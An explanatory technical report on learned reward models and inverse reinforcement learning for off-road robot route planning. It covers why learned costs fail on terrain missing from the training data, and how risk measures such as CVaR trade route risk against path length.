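# Learned reward models for robot path planning under distribution shift, and the trade-off between risk and path length

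## What is a learned reward model, and how does a robot plan a route with it?

A learned reward model is a function, fitted to data, that scores how desirable each place or path is for a robot. Self-driving off-road vehicles use such models to choose a route. The score combines factors that a human driver weighs without stating, such as the chance of getting stuck, wear on the vehicle, time and distance. Roboticists often work with the negative of the reward, which they call cost, so the route with the highest total reward is the one with the lowest total cost.

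The method has been in use since the 2000s. Its main weakness is that a model fitted to driving on gravel and grass still returns a number for mud, and the planner uses that number whether or not any data supports it.

### From sensors to a route

*TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes a system on a full-scale all-terrain vehicle. The vehicle carries a camera, an inertial sensor and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Software merges successive readings into a map centred on the vehicle, 100 metres on a side, with cells 0.4 metres wide. Each cell stores the height and slope of the ground, the height of whatever stands on it, 16 scores for how well the cell matches various visual classes, and 32 values from a pretrained vision network.

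In the standard notation, the robot's position is its state, s (fuller treatments add heading and speed), and the list of numbers for that position is the feature vector, φ(s). A reward model turns φ(s) into a single number. The simplest version is linear:

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each weight in w sets how much one feature affects the reward R(s). The reward of a path is the sum of R(s) over the cells it crosses. A cost map presents the same information as a grid, where each cell holds the cost of driving over it.

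If every cell has a positive cost, longer paths add up more cost, so a detour is worthwhile only when the cells it avoids cost more than the cells it adds. For example, if a trail cell costs 1 and a bush cell costs 5, it is worth crossing four trail cells to avoid one bush cell, but not six. The same cell costs therefore determine both what the robot avoids and how far it detours to do so.

The planner then searches for the route with the lowest total cost. *Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) used Field D*, a grid-search algorithm suited to maps that change as the vehicle moves. *TravSUITE* uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which simulates many slightly different steering and throttle sequences, scores the path that each produces, and averages the sequences, giving the most weight to those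 with the lowest scores. The score is the sum of the cell costs, a weighted distance from the end of the path to the goal, and a near-infinite penalty for exceeding a learned speed limit. The onboard laptop updates the map and its costs about five times a second.

A neural network can replace the linear formula. It takes in the whole grid of features and outputs the cost map, so the cost of each cell can depend on combinations of features (tall and soft, tall and hard) and on neighbouring cells. Wulfmeier and colleagues built an early network of this kind in 2016. According to *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021), it needed only three inputs per cell: the mean and variance of the lidar heights, and whether the cell was visible to the sensor.

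In one off-road study, learning the costs mattered far more than the extra flexibility of a neural network. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, 2023) measured how far planned paths strayed from those of human drivers, using a distance score where lower is better. A hand-made obstacle map scored 3.22, a learned linear model 1.85 and the best network 1.79. Another network, which differed only in its output function, scored 1.97, worse than the linear model. The paper also warns that large networks can give confident but wrong costs for terrain features that rarely occur in the data.

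### Why engineers learn the reward

For years engineers wrote cost functions by hand. One example is Crusher, an off-road vehicle that Silver and colleagues tested across the United States in the 2000s. Its perception system produced dozens of features per location, many with no obvious bearing on cost, such as a blue tint to the ground. Over more than three years the team made 145 changes to the structure of the cost function and more than 300 to its parameters. Silver and colleagues estimated that this easily took hundreds of hours. The demonstrations that replaced this hand-tuning took a few hours to collect and covered about 3 kilometres of driving.

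Besides saving labour, learning a reward from demonstrations spares people from having to state trade-offs they cannot put into numbers. They drive well over rough ground but cannot say how many metres of dense vegetation they would cross to avoid a small ditch. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng likewise argued for learning from demonstrations of driving because it is hard to write down exactly how the different aims trade off.

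The Crusher team also ran an early field comparison, driving the same course once with a cost map learned from overhead imagery and once with a hand-engineered one. They repeated the comparison months later at another site. With the learned map, the vehicle drove 2% farther on the first course but accumulated 23% less cost, and on the second it drove 3% farther with 15% less cost. A separate, hand-built function on the vehicle calculated these costs, so the learned map was not used to score its own routes. Two courses are a small sample, but Crusher went on to cover more than 600 kilometres of monitored driving with learned maps.

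A reward learned with one planner may not work with another. Crusher had a long-range planner for the overall route and a short-range planner that accounted for how the vehicle could turn. In a further trial, the team learned costs using the long-range planner and then drove with both. Safety-related emergency stops were twice as frequent as with the hand-engineered system, because costs just high enough to steer the long-range planner round a tree were too low for the short-range one.

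### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward that would explain observed good behaviour, whereas ordinary planning starts from a reward and finds good behaviour. The idea goes back to work on control theory in 1964, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) set it out for sequential decisions in general. They also characterised the set of all rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal. This set is large and includes a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every path optimal, so we cannot identify the driver's reward from the data alone.

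Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with the ambiguity by treating the driver as slightly random. In their model a path is exponentially more likely the higher its total reward:

P(path) = exp(R(path)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely. Of all the distributions whose paths cross each kind of terrain as often, on average, as the driver did, this one has the maximum entropy, so it builds in no other preference. It also allows for imperfect driving, because clumsy paths have a low probability instead of zero.

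Training adjusts w until the demonstrated paths are as probable as possible. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight, has a simple form:

gradient = expert feature counts − learner's expected feature counts

In a small invented example, the ground has three terrains, trail, grass and brush, and each feature counts the cells of one terrain along a route. There are two routes to the goal, a long one that crosses 10 trail cells and 2 grass cells, and a short one that crosses 2 trail, 3 grass and 3 brush cells. The driver takes the long route. Training starts with every weight at −1, so the long route has a reward of −12 and the short one −8, and the model assigns the driver's choice a probability of only 2%.

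| Terrain | Expert count | Learner's expected count | Gradient | Weight after one step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail | 10 | 2.14 | +7.86 | −0.21 |
| Grass | 2 | 2.98 | −0.98 | −1.10 |
| Brush | 0 | 2.95 | −2.95 | −1.29 |

The reward for trail rises because the driver used more of it than the model predicted, and the reward for brush falls because the driver used none. After this one step, the long route has a probability of 96%. A fourth terrain that appeared on neither route would have had a count of zero in both columns, so its weight would not have changed.

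Real maps contain too many paths to list, so Ziebart and colleagues computed the expected visit counts with one recursive pass backwards from the goal and another forwards from the start. Both off-road systems by Triest and colleagues instead generate the learner's paths with MPPI, which also limits them to paths the vehicle can physically follow. With a neural network, training subtracts the learner's visits from the expert's in each cell and passes the difference back through the network to adjust its parameters. Crusher's method, maximum margin planning, did not use probabilities. It required the demonstrated path to score better than any alternative by a margin, but its updates also compared expert and learner visit counts.

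Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on over 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips held out of training, the model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's, compared with 72% for the route with the shortest expected time. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) describe a variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, as the most popular form of IRL.

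The largest published use is also on roads. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, fitted rewards to 110 million trips on a road network with 200 million states. A suggested route counted as a match only if it was identical to the driven one. For cars, the share of matches rose from 42.8% under the hand-tuned baseline to 49.6%. The paper reports this as a relative gain of 15.9%, and gives a relative gain of 24.1% for two-wheelers. According to Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, servers compute the reward of every road segment once, in advance, and a fast graph search then finds the route for each request.

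Most of that model's 360 million parameters are separate corrections for single road segments, and they account for most of its advantage over simpler rewards. In Nottingham, one of them fixed an error in the map data. The old system treated a road as private because it had a gate, and sent drivers on a long detour, although the gate was almost never closed. Enough drivers had gone through for the model to learn a large positive reward for the segment. An off-road robot can't rely on such corrections, because it has to assign rewards to ground that nobody has driven, from features alone.

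### Rewards, physical quantities and policies

A reward learned from demonstrations reflects the driver's preferences as well as the terrain. *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning* (2019) describes four cost maps trained on different driving behaviour. All four gave trees and bushes a high cost, but they gave pits in the road a high cost only when the demonstrators had steered round them.

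Other systems learn to predict a physical quantity that the vehicle can measure itself. *EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) predicts traction, the ratio of achieved to commanded speed, and plans for the shortest travel time given that traction. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) reviews related systems that predict vertical acceleration, or roughness measured at the suspension. These predictions need no expert, and the robot can check them against what happens next. However, they do not determine which outcomes the robot should prefer. Silver and colleagues pointed out that a robot that learns only its own speed on each terrain cannot distinguish two surfaces that are equally fast when one is more dangerous.

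A policy maps observations directly to actions, without a cost map. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a recent shift towards such end-to-end models. There are still few off-road examples, and *TADPO* (2026) finds that they often focus on avoiding the next obstacle and lack long-term planning. A reward also transfers more easily than a policy. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called the reward the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". When the goal moves, the planner can search again with the same reward, whereas a policy must have learned to handle every goal. This report covers learned rewards and learned physical quantities, not policies.

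In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) learn a map of passable ground from 1,130 kilometres of human GPS tracks without inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They count ground that somebody drove over as passable and all other ground as unknown, and train the map from satellite images and aerial lidar with no planner in the training loop. The tracks come from unknown vehicles, so there is no single driver whose reward IRL could recover. The map covers ground well beyond the range of onboard sensors.

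### Distribution shift and two kinds of uncertainty

All of these models depend on their training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in that data and those in which the robot operates. It can be caused by a new site, snow on a trail recorded in summer, rain that makes firm soil slippery, or an object that did not appear in any training drive.

The effect of distribution shift varies a great deal. Barnes and colleagues tested rewards trained in one city on data from another. The Barcelona model lost 9.1% in accuracy in Syracuse, while the Nottingham model did slightly better in Barcelona than Barcelona's own. In *TravSUITE*, a model trained on part of one site matched human paths almost as well at a second site (1.40 on the distance score) as on unseen parts of the first (1.39). Its training data covered all four seasons, so it included snow, but it did not include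 traffic cones. In the field trial, the version that planned without allowing for uncertainty planned a route through the cones. A model can fail on a well-known trail because of one unfamiliar object, even if it works in a new place where the ground has familiar features.

Cai and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty in planning. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation that remains however much data the robot collects. For example, two patches of vegetation can look identical to the sensors but give different traction, because the sensors do not detect what makes them differ. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and more driving on the terrain would reduce it. That driving is often difficult because nobody wants to gather examples of collisions or falls off cliffs, so data tends to be missing where a wrong cost estimate would do the most harm.

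The two kinds of uncertainty call for different treatment. A planner can account for aleatoric uncertainty by using, for example, conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst share of outcomes. CVaR is only as good as the predicted outcomes behind it, and those predictions are in doubt on terrain missing from the training data. An ordinary cost map does not show which predictions are in doubt, since a cell with a cost of 3 may be based on an hour of driving over similar ground or on none.

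## Why does a learned reward fail on terrain missing from its training data?

If no training drive went near mud, a linear reward model's weight for mud often stays at its initial value. In a neural network, the value assigned to mud is a side effect of training on other terrain.

### Ground that gives no training signal

In maximum entropy IRL, a terrain's weight moves only when the driver's count for it differs from the learner's. If the training maps contain no mud, both counts are zero:

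gradient for mud = 0 − 0 = 0

The weight of a terrain missing from the training maps keeps its starting value, no matter how many drives the team adds on those maps. In the earlier example of the driver who avoids brush, one training step lowers the weight of grass from −1 to −1.10. The driver never saw mud, so its weight stays at −1, and the model now ranks mud above grass, which the driver did cross. Starting every weight at 0 produces the same order.

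Many training procedures also penalise large weights to stop the model from fitting noise. *Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) includes such a penalty in the objective for its urban cost maps. The penalty pushes every weight towards zero, and the training data contain no mud to counteract it. If all the familiar terrains have a positive cost, mud moves towards having the lowest cost on the map. Triest and colleagues mention a highway-driving system whose designers deliberately pushed unvisited cells to zero cost to remove spurious patches from the cost map.

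The training signal about mud disappears only when the driver's and the learner's routes both avoid it. A driver who steers round a mudhole still provides plenty of information, because the learner's early routes go through it. The driver's routes cross mud less often than the learner's, so training lowers the reward for mud.

A learned reward can also wrongly penalise ground that the driver had no chance to reach. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016), in *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, found false obstacles in all their learned cost maps from about 13 metres out, which was the length of the demonstrated paths. The learner's routes extended farther than the driver's, so training treated distant ground as ground the driver had avoided. Whether the model overestimates or underestimates the cost of unfamiliar ground therefore depends partly on how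 the team divided its recordings into demonstrations.

### Many rewards fit the same driving

Missing terrain is one case of a wider problem: different reward weights can fit the same demonstrations equally well, which is why Gammelli and colleagues call IRL inherently ill-posed. Under maximum entropy IRL, the probability of a route depends only on how its reward compares with the rewards of the other available routes, so a change to the weights that shifts all those rewards equally doesn't affect the fit. If the training maps contain no mud, changing the mud weight leaves every route's reward unchanged, so the demonstrations can't determine that weight.

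The model can also fail to learn the reward for a terrain that the driver crossed in the training data. Suppose every route to the goal crosses the same five-metre ford. The driver's and learner's routes then both include five metres of ford, so the gradient for the ford's reward is zero and the data fit a high reward as well as a low one. The model can learn the ford's reward only from maps that also offer a way around it.

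*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) expresses this through the curvature of the training loss. Where curvature is high in some direction, a small change in the reward visibly changes the best behaviour, so a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the reward in that direction. If the curvature is zero, no number of demonstrations is enough. In the simple route model, the curvature for mud is the variance in metres of mud across the available routes, which is zero when no route has mud or all have the same amount.

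A learned reward can fit its training data well and still be badly wrong. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct a world with two states, where the true reward is 1 in one state and 0 in the other. They use two experts in two training environments where actions have almost no effect on which state comes next, so an expert behaves nearly the same whichever state it prefers. The negative of the true reward therefore fits both experts almost perfectly, but a policy trained on it does badly in a new environment where actions do affect the next state. The example satisfies a condition that earlier theory gave for recovering the reward, but that theory assumed complete knowledge of the experts' policies and ignored small errors.

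Test drives in the training environment miss mistakes in how a learned reward ranks the robot's fallback options. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a model that ranks A first, then C, then B. The robot goes to A and looks reliable. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice. For a vehicle, A might be a trail that a fallen tree later blocks.

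When several rewards fit the demonstrations, one response is to average over them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare this with two alternatives. Most methods pick one fitting reward, which may be wrong. A worst-case method minimises the largest loss under any fitting reward, which can be very conservative and is hard to compute. Averaging minimises the mean loss over the fitting rewards. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, this only requires planning once with the average reward, or centroid.

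The average depends on which rewards are included. The full set is unbounded, and the usual remedy, restricting every reward value to between −1 and 1, favours some expert policies over others before any data arrive. Lazzati and Metelli instead bound the values and advantages that each reward produces, which gives every deterministic policy equal weight. For an optimal expert, the resulting average, or centroid, gives the expert's action a reward of 1 and every other action 0 in states the expert visited. In states missing from the data, their algorithm gives each of the A possible actions a reward of 1/A, so 0.2 if there are five.

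The reward-learning method that Lazzati and Metelli studied gives all unvisited ground the same neutral default value, whether it is mud, ice or good trail, because it works on a table of states without terrain features. They tested it on 10-by-10 grids in which the new environment reversed the movement commands and sometimes closed off cells. The resulting policies mostly replayed the expert's actions.

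An average also discards the spread. A mud cost known to be 10 and one equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 20 have the same average, so a planner that uses only the average treats them alike. A posterior over rewards (a probability for each candidate reward, given the demonstrations) keeps the spread.

### Neural networks and false confidence

In a neural network, mud rarely has a weight of its own. The same parameters help to set the reward of every terrain, so training on grass also changes the value of mud. For a small training step, the change is roughly:

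change in R(mud) ≈ step size × sum over cells of (expert visits − learner visits) × ∇R(cell)·∇R(mud)

Here ∇R(x) lists how strongly each parameter affects the reward of x, and the dot product is large when the same parameters affect both the training cell and the mud. In a linear model with one feature per terrain, the dot product of mud with any other terrain is zero, which gives the zero gradient again. In a neural network the dot product is almost never zero, and the network gives mud the reward of whatever ground it processes in a similar way.

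That similarity comes from the sensors and the training data, and it may have little to do with how the ground behaves under a wheel. Smooth mud can match a smooth path on all three lidar inputs to the urban cost maps in *Watch This*. Wulfmeier and colleagues noted that grass can also look much like a pathway in the lidar features, even where the vehicle should keep off it. They describe the results of guessing by similarity as artefacts and noisy reward maps.

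To address this, they first trained the network to reproduce a hand-made cost map, which supplies a target for every cell, and then refined it with about 25,000 demonstrations from 13 drivers in Milton Keynes. On a distance score for matching human paths, where lower is better, the hand-made map scored 0.286, the network without pretraining 0.218 and the pretrained network 0.182. The pretrained network also handled rare cases better, marking slopes as passable and stairs as impassable. On terrain missing from the demonstrations, though, such a network still relies on the engineers' judgement, so its value for mud is only as good as the hand-made rule for mud.

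Ordinary test scores do not measure how a network handles new terrain. The test set in *Watch This* was a random 5% of the recorded paths, from the same drives as the other 95%. The recordings covered a little over 120 kilometres, but the 25,000 paths, at about 15 metres each, total 375 kilometres, so many test paths must have overlapped with training paths. The score therefore measures how well the network predicts human driving in places it has effectively seen.

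The network's output also doesn't show when a prediction has little support in the training data. Triest and colleagues found that networks trained on the same demonstrations can learn meaningfully different cost functions, although in theory maximum entropy IRL should favour a single solution. This was their reason for training 16 networks and examining how much their predictions differed.

A similar failure appears in robot manipulation. *RoboScape-R* (2025) compared several sources of reward on a task with unfamiliar objects, such as picking up garlic after training on a bell pepper. A reward computed from the simulator's physical state still worked, but a learned reward module that had not trained on the new scene gave a "meaningless reward". The comparison shows the reward curve of only one successful attempt, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

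### Classifiers with no class for mud

Some systems sort the ground into classes before they assign costs. Triest and colleagues describe one system in which designers set the cost of each class by hand, and they criticise that mapping as coarse. They also describe a system that learned the class costs from demonstrations. In both systems, how well the cost model can distinguish mud from other ground depends on the list of classes.

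A standard classifier produces probabilities that add up to 1 over the classes it knows. If those classes are trail, grass and brush, it has to divide the probability among them even when the terrain is mud. Suppose it gives 70% to trail, 20% to grass and 10% to brush, with costs of 1, 2 and 5 respectively. The expected cost of the mud is then 0.7 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.6. The expected cost can never exceed 5, the highest cost of any known class, even if the vehicle would sink in the mud.

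The classifier also makes unfamiliar terrain hard to detect in later stages, because the reward model receives an input that resembles slightly odd trail, which is well inside its training data. Training 16 reward models on the classifier's output classes would not help much, because all 16 would be trained on many examples of trail and would give similar rewards for it. Any check for unfamiliar ground has to use the sensor data, or at least features computed before classification.

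### Features that agreed in training and then come apart

A learned reward can fail on a new combination of features even if each feature appeared many times in training. Suppose that all the soft ground in the training data was rough, and no other ground was. The driver avoids this ground because it is soft, at a true cost of 8 per metre, and roughness adds no cost. Both features have the same count on every training route, so their weights receive the same gradient. If the weights also start at the same value, training assigns a cost of 4 per metre to each feature.

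This split fits the training maps perfectly. On smooth mud, which is soft without being rough, the model assigns a penalty of 4 per metre instead of 8. On firm, rocky ground it assigns 4 instead of 0, which sends the vehicle on needless detours. More demonstrations on the same kind of terrain don't change how the penalty is split between softness and roughness. The same error occurs outside driving. Amin, Dennler and Bobu point out in *GIFT* (2026) that a robot that watches people keep coffee away from a laptop may learn to avoid laptops.

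Features rarely agree perfectly in training data, but a few exceptions may not be enough for training to tell them apart. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a simulated mouse that should find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so going to the corner works nearly as well as going to the cheese. They prove that if the share of training mazes that separate the two goals is no larger than the error that training tolerates, a policy can count as near-optimal in training and still go to the corner in deployment.

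Suppose the cheese is out of its usual place in one training maze out of 1,000, and a policy fails completely in that maze. If returns range from 0 to 1, this failure lowers the policy's average return by at most 0.001. Training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible average return can therefore still produce this policy. If the cheese is out of its usual place in most deployment mazes, the policy will fail in most of them.

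The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find it. In the paper's grid-world experiments, standard training on randomly varied mazes did produce the failure. The paper's alternative method, which keeps generating mazes where the current policy falls furthest short of the best one, was more robust, though not perfectly so. The policies in these experiments trained on the true reward, which a robot learning from human drivers does not have. For such a robot, the equivalent remedy would be to find maps where softness and roughness don't occur together and have somebody drive them.

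### From a wrong weight to a wrong route

How much damage a wrong weight does depends on the routes available. For a linear reward, the loss has a simple upper limit. Write w* for the true weights, ŵ for the learned ones, and φ(route) for the total of each feature along a route. "Best" is the route with the highest true reward, and "chosen" is the one the planner picks. The true loss is:

loss = w*·(φ(best) − φ(chosen))

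The planner picked the route with the highest learned reward, so ŵ·φ(chosen) is at least as large as ŵ·φ(best). That makes ŵ·(φ(best) − φ(chosen)) zero or negative, and subtracting it from the loss can only increase the total:

loss ≤ (w* − ŵ)·(φ(best) − φ(chosen))

An error in a feature's weight matters only to the extent that the best route and the chosen route differ in that feature. If only the mud weight is wrong, the chosen route is worse than the best one by at most the error per metre times the extra metres of mud on the chosen route. On a map without mud this is zero, however large the error, so a team could test the robot on thousands of mud-free maps and see perfect planning.

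Suppose trail costs 1 per metre and mud truly costs 10, but the learned cost of mud is also 1.

| Route | Trail | Mud | True cost | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 60 m | 0 m | 60 | 60 |
| Short cut | 20 m | 10 m | 120 | 30 |

The planner takes the short cut and loses 60. The most it could lose over 10 metres of mud is 9 × 10 = 90, and the actual loss is lower by 30, which is the saving the planner predicted. Over 100 metres of mud, the limit would be 900.

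A reward model with a low average error on its training data can still be badly wrong on rare terrain. If mud makes up one training cell in 1,000 and the average error is 0.01 per cell, the error on mud could be as high as 10 per cell. Mud has little effect on the average because it is rare in the training data, but if the model gives mud too high a reward, the planner may send the vehicle through it for most of a route.

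Gleave and colleagues define a distance between two reward functions, measured over a chosen set of sample movements, and prove that it limits how much a robot can lose by optimising one reward when the other is true. The limit includes a factor K, which caps how many times more often the optimised behaviour may make any movement than that movement occurs in the samples. If crossing a certain patch of mud is one sample in 1,000 and the optimised robot is certain to cross it at some moment, K is at least 1,000. If the samples contain no mud and the robot drives into it, no finite K exists, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

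Even where the guarantee applies, *STARC* (2023) argues that it limits the wrong quantity, because what usually matters is the loss as a share of the available reward. The paper proves that Gleave and colleagues' distance puts no useful limit on that share.

### Planning selects underpriced routes

The learned reward for mud could be too high or too low, but these errors do not balance out across routes. The planner chooses the route with the highest predicted reward, so it favors routes whose reward is overestimated.

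Suppose two routes have the same true cost, and the learned cost of each is wrong by 10, independently and with equal chance of being too high or too low. In three of the four equally likely cases, at least one route's cost is underestimated, and the planner chooses such a route. In the fourth, both costs are overestimated. The average error on the chosen route is therefore (−10 − 10 − 10 + 10) / 4 = −5, even though each estimate is right on average.

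Having more routes to choose from makes this worse. With n such routes, the chosen one looks worse than it is only if all of them do, so its average error is −10 × (1 − 2^(1−n)). That is −7.5 for three routes and almost −10 for ten. A planner that samples many steering sequences compares far more than ten routes, but real routes share cells and therefore errors, which weakens the effect.

Prediction errors lead the planner to a worse route only when the routes' true costs differ. If the true costs are equal, the journey is just worse than predicted. Suppose a trail route has a true cost of 100, which the model predicts correctly, and a mud route has a true cost of 130, which the model is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate by 40. When the model predicts 170 for the mud, the error does no harm because the planner stays on the trail, which is the better route. But if it predicts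 90, the planner takes the mud route, which costs 30 more than the trail.

Choosing the route with the highest predicted reward does the most damage on unfamiliar terrain. The model's predictions for familiar ground are close to right, so a familiar route seldom looks much better than it is, but a large overestimate for mud can make a muddy route look far better than any other on the map. If the model overestimates the reward for one metre of mud because it gives mud the wrong weight, it does the same for every other metre, and the errors add up along the route instead of cancelling.

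### When a learned reward transfers

Learned rewards often work in new places. The cost function in *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* correctly gave walls and lava a higher cost than lawn in new grid layouts, and the robot reached its goal more often than with an earlier deep IRL method. These layouts contained the same kinds of cell as the training layouts. TravSUITE's success at a second off-road site and its trouble with traffic cones fit the same pattern.

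Because of the limit on the loss, wrong weights do no harm if the new routes differ only in features, or combinations of features, whose penalties the training routes revealed. The location can be completely new, and even the terrain can be new if its features are informative and the reward formula holds for them. A model that has learned the penalty for softness from sand could penalize mud sensibly if the robot can measure softness and if softness deserves about the same penalty in both. If each terrain had its own separate feature, the model could learn nothing about mud from sand.

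Theoretical work on transfer gives a similar condition, mostly for environments that differ in how actions move the robot. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a reward that fits the experts in two environments is safe to use in a third if watching an expert there would reveal nothing more about the reward. Villin and colleagues split the possible loss in a new environment into a part that shrinks with more demonstrations and a part that depends on how much the new environment relies on aspects of the reward that none of the training environments could reveal. More demonstrations in the training environments cannot reduce the second part.

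Their simulations suggest that the variety of demonstrations matters more than their number. They gave each method 100 demonstrations in small random environments with 20 states, then measured its worst loss over 1,000 new environments. When all the demonstrations came from a single environment, that loss was 0.18. When the same number rotated through ten environments that differed evenly from one another, it was 0.03. With a less even set, rotation gave 0.20, and choosing the most informative environment each time reduced it to 0.13. A vehicle may likewise learn more from driving at ten sites with different ground than from ten times as much driving at one site, though nobody has shown this for terrain with the same method.

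*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how experts behave, demonstrations from a single environment leave the reward too ambiguous to guarantee the right behaviour once the effects of actions change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that demonstrations from two experts in sufficiently different environments can let the reward transfer to any other environment, and that one expert can be enough for small changes. Making the reward depend only on the robot's state, as a cost map does, also removes some of the ambiguity. None of these results determines the right reward for terrain that was absent from every training map.

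Mud changes how the vehicle moves as well as how desirable the ground is. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the error in a new environment into error in the learned reward and error from limited data on the effects of actions there. A planner with the right reward for mud can still fail if its vehicle model is based on the grip of dry gravel, because it will choose a path the vehicle cannot follow.

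## How is route risk measured and traded against path length?

Reward models that fit the same demonstrations can still score the same route differently, but a planner needs one score per route to compare them. A risk measure combines a route's possible scores into one number, and the choice of measure can change which route the robot takes.

In an invented example, a robot can take a 100-metre route that crosses 20 metres of unfamiliar ground, or a 150-metre detour on known ground. Known ground carries a penalty of 1 per metre. Five equally likely reward models, such as five networks trained on the same drives, assign the unfamiliar ground penalties of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 10 per metre. The short route's total penalty is 100 under three of the models, 120 under the fourth and 280 under the fifth, while the detour's is 150 under all five.

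### One route, many scores

The simplest measure is the share of the path on dangerous ground, which is 20% for the short route if all unfamiliar ground counts as dangerous. It needs no cost estimates, which makes it useful for scoring finished drives, but it is a poor objective for a planner. It counts a puddle as much as a bog, and the robot can lower its share to 10% by driving 100 metres of loops on safe trail, even though it still crosses the same 20 metres of unfamiliar ground.

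Expected cost weights each possible cost z by its probability p:

E[Z] = Σ p·z = (100 + 100 + 100 + 120 + 280) / 5 = 140

A planner that minimises expected cost takes the short route because its cost is 10 lower on average, even though one model in five gives that route nearly twice the cost of the detour. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car does not crash on average. A planner that instead minimises the worst case, here max(Z) = 280, would accept a detour of up to 280 metres. They remark that a car whose only goal was never to crash would stay in the garage. The worst case also depends on how many models the team trains, since an extra model can raise it but never lower it.

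Other measures fall between these extremes. One adds a multiple κ of the standard deviation σ to the mean:

score = E[Z] + κσ

Here σ is 70.4, so the planner takes the detour for any κ above about 0.14.

A probability limit, or chance constraint, rejects a route if the probability that its cost exceeds a threshold, P(Z > threshold), is greater than δ. The short route costs more than 150 with probability 20%, so a limit of 10% rules it out and a limit of 25% allows it. Such limits suit yes-or-no events like collisions, but they ignore how far a cost exceeds the threshold. Value at risk (VaR), the lowest cost that the route exceeds with probability at most α, has the same weakness. At α = 0.2 the short route's VaR is 120, and it would still be 120 if the fifth model assigned the unfamiliar ground a cost of a million per metre.

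### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the costs in the worst share α of outcomes, so the size of the worst cost does matter:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(Z) dτ

At α = 0.4 the tail contains the worst two of the five models, and the short route scores (280 + 120) / 2 = 200. When the tail covers only part of a model's probability, only that part counts, so at α = 0.5 the score is (0.2 × 280 + 0.2 × 120 + 0.1 × 100) / 0.5 = 180. Between α = 0.4 and α = 1 the score is 100 + 40/α, which equals 150 at α = 0.8. The planner therefore takes the short route when α is above 0.8 and the detour when α is below it.

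| Measure | Short route | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share on unfamiliar ground | 20% | 0% | Detour |
| Expected cost (CVaR at α = 1) | 140 | 150 | Short route |
| Mean + 0.842σ | 199 | 150 | Detour |
| Mean + 1.645σ | 256 | 150 | Detour |
| VaR, α = 0.2 | 120 | 150 | Short route |
| CVaR, α = 0.4 | 200 | 150 | Detour |
| Worst case (CVaR at α ≤ 0.2) | 280 | 150 | Detour |

CVaR can also be interpreted as the highest expected cost that could result if each outcome were up to 1/α times as likely as assumed. At α = 0.4 the factor is 2.5, so the two models that predict the highest costs could each have a probability of 50% instead of 20%, which again gives 200. Treating the five models as equally likely is usually a convenient assumption, so some protection against it being wrong is useful. But if all five models assigned the unfamiliar ground a cost of 1, CVaR would be 100 at every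 α, however dangerous the ground was.

Papers define α in opposite ways. In this section, α is the share of worst outcomes included in the average, so a smaller α means more caution. *RCSP* (2026), a planner for robots among moving obstacles, and *Learning Smooth State-Dependent Traversability from Dense Point Clouds* (2025) use this definition. *STEP* (Fan, Otsu and colleagues, 2021), *DR2-MPPI* (2026) and *EGT* (2026) define α as the share of outcomes left out of the average. An α of 0.1 is therefore cautious in *RCSP* but close to the mean in *STEP*. The 2023 cost-map study by Triest and colleagues uses a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is the mean and negative values average the best outcomes instead of the worst. Majumdar and Pavone's formula averages the worst share α of outcomes, although their accompanying sentence describes a tail of 1 − α.

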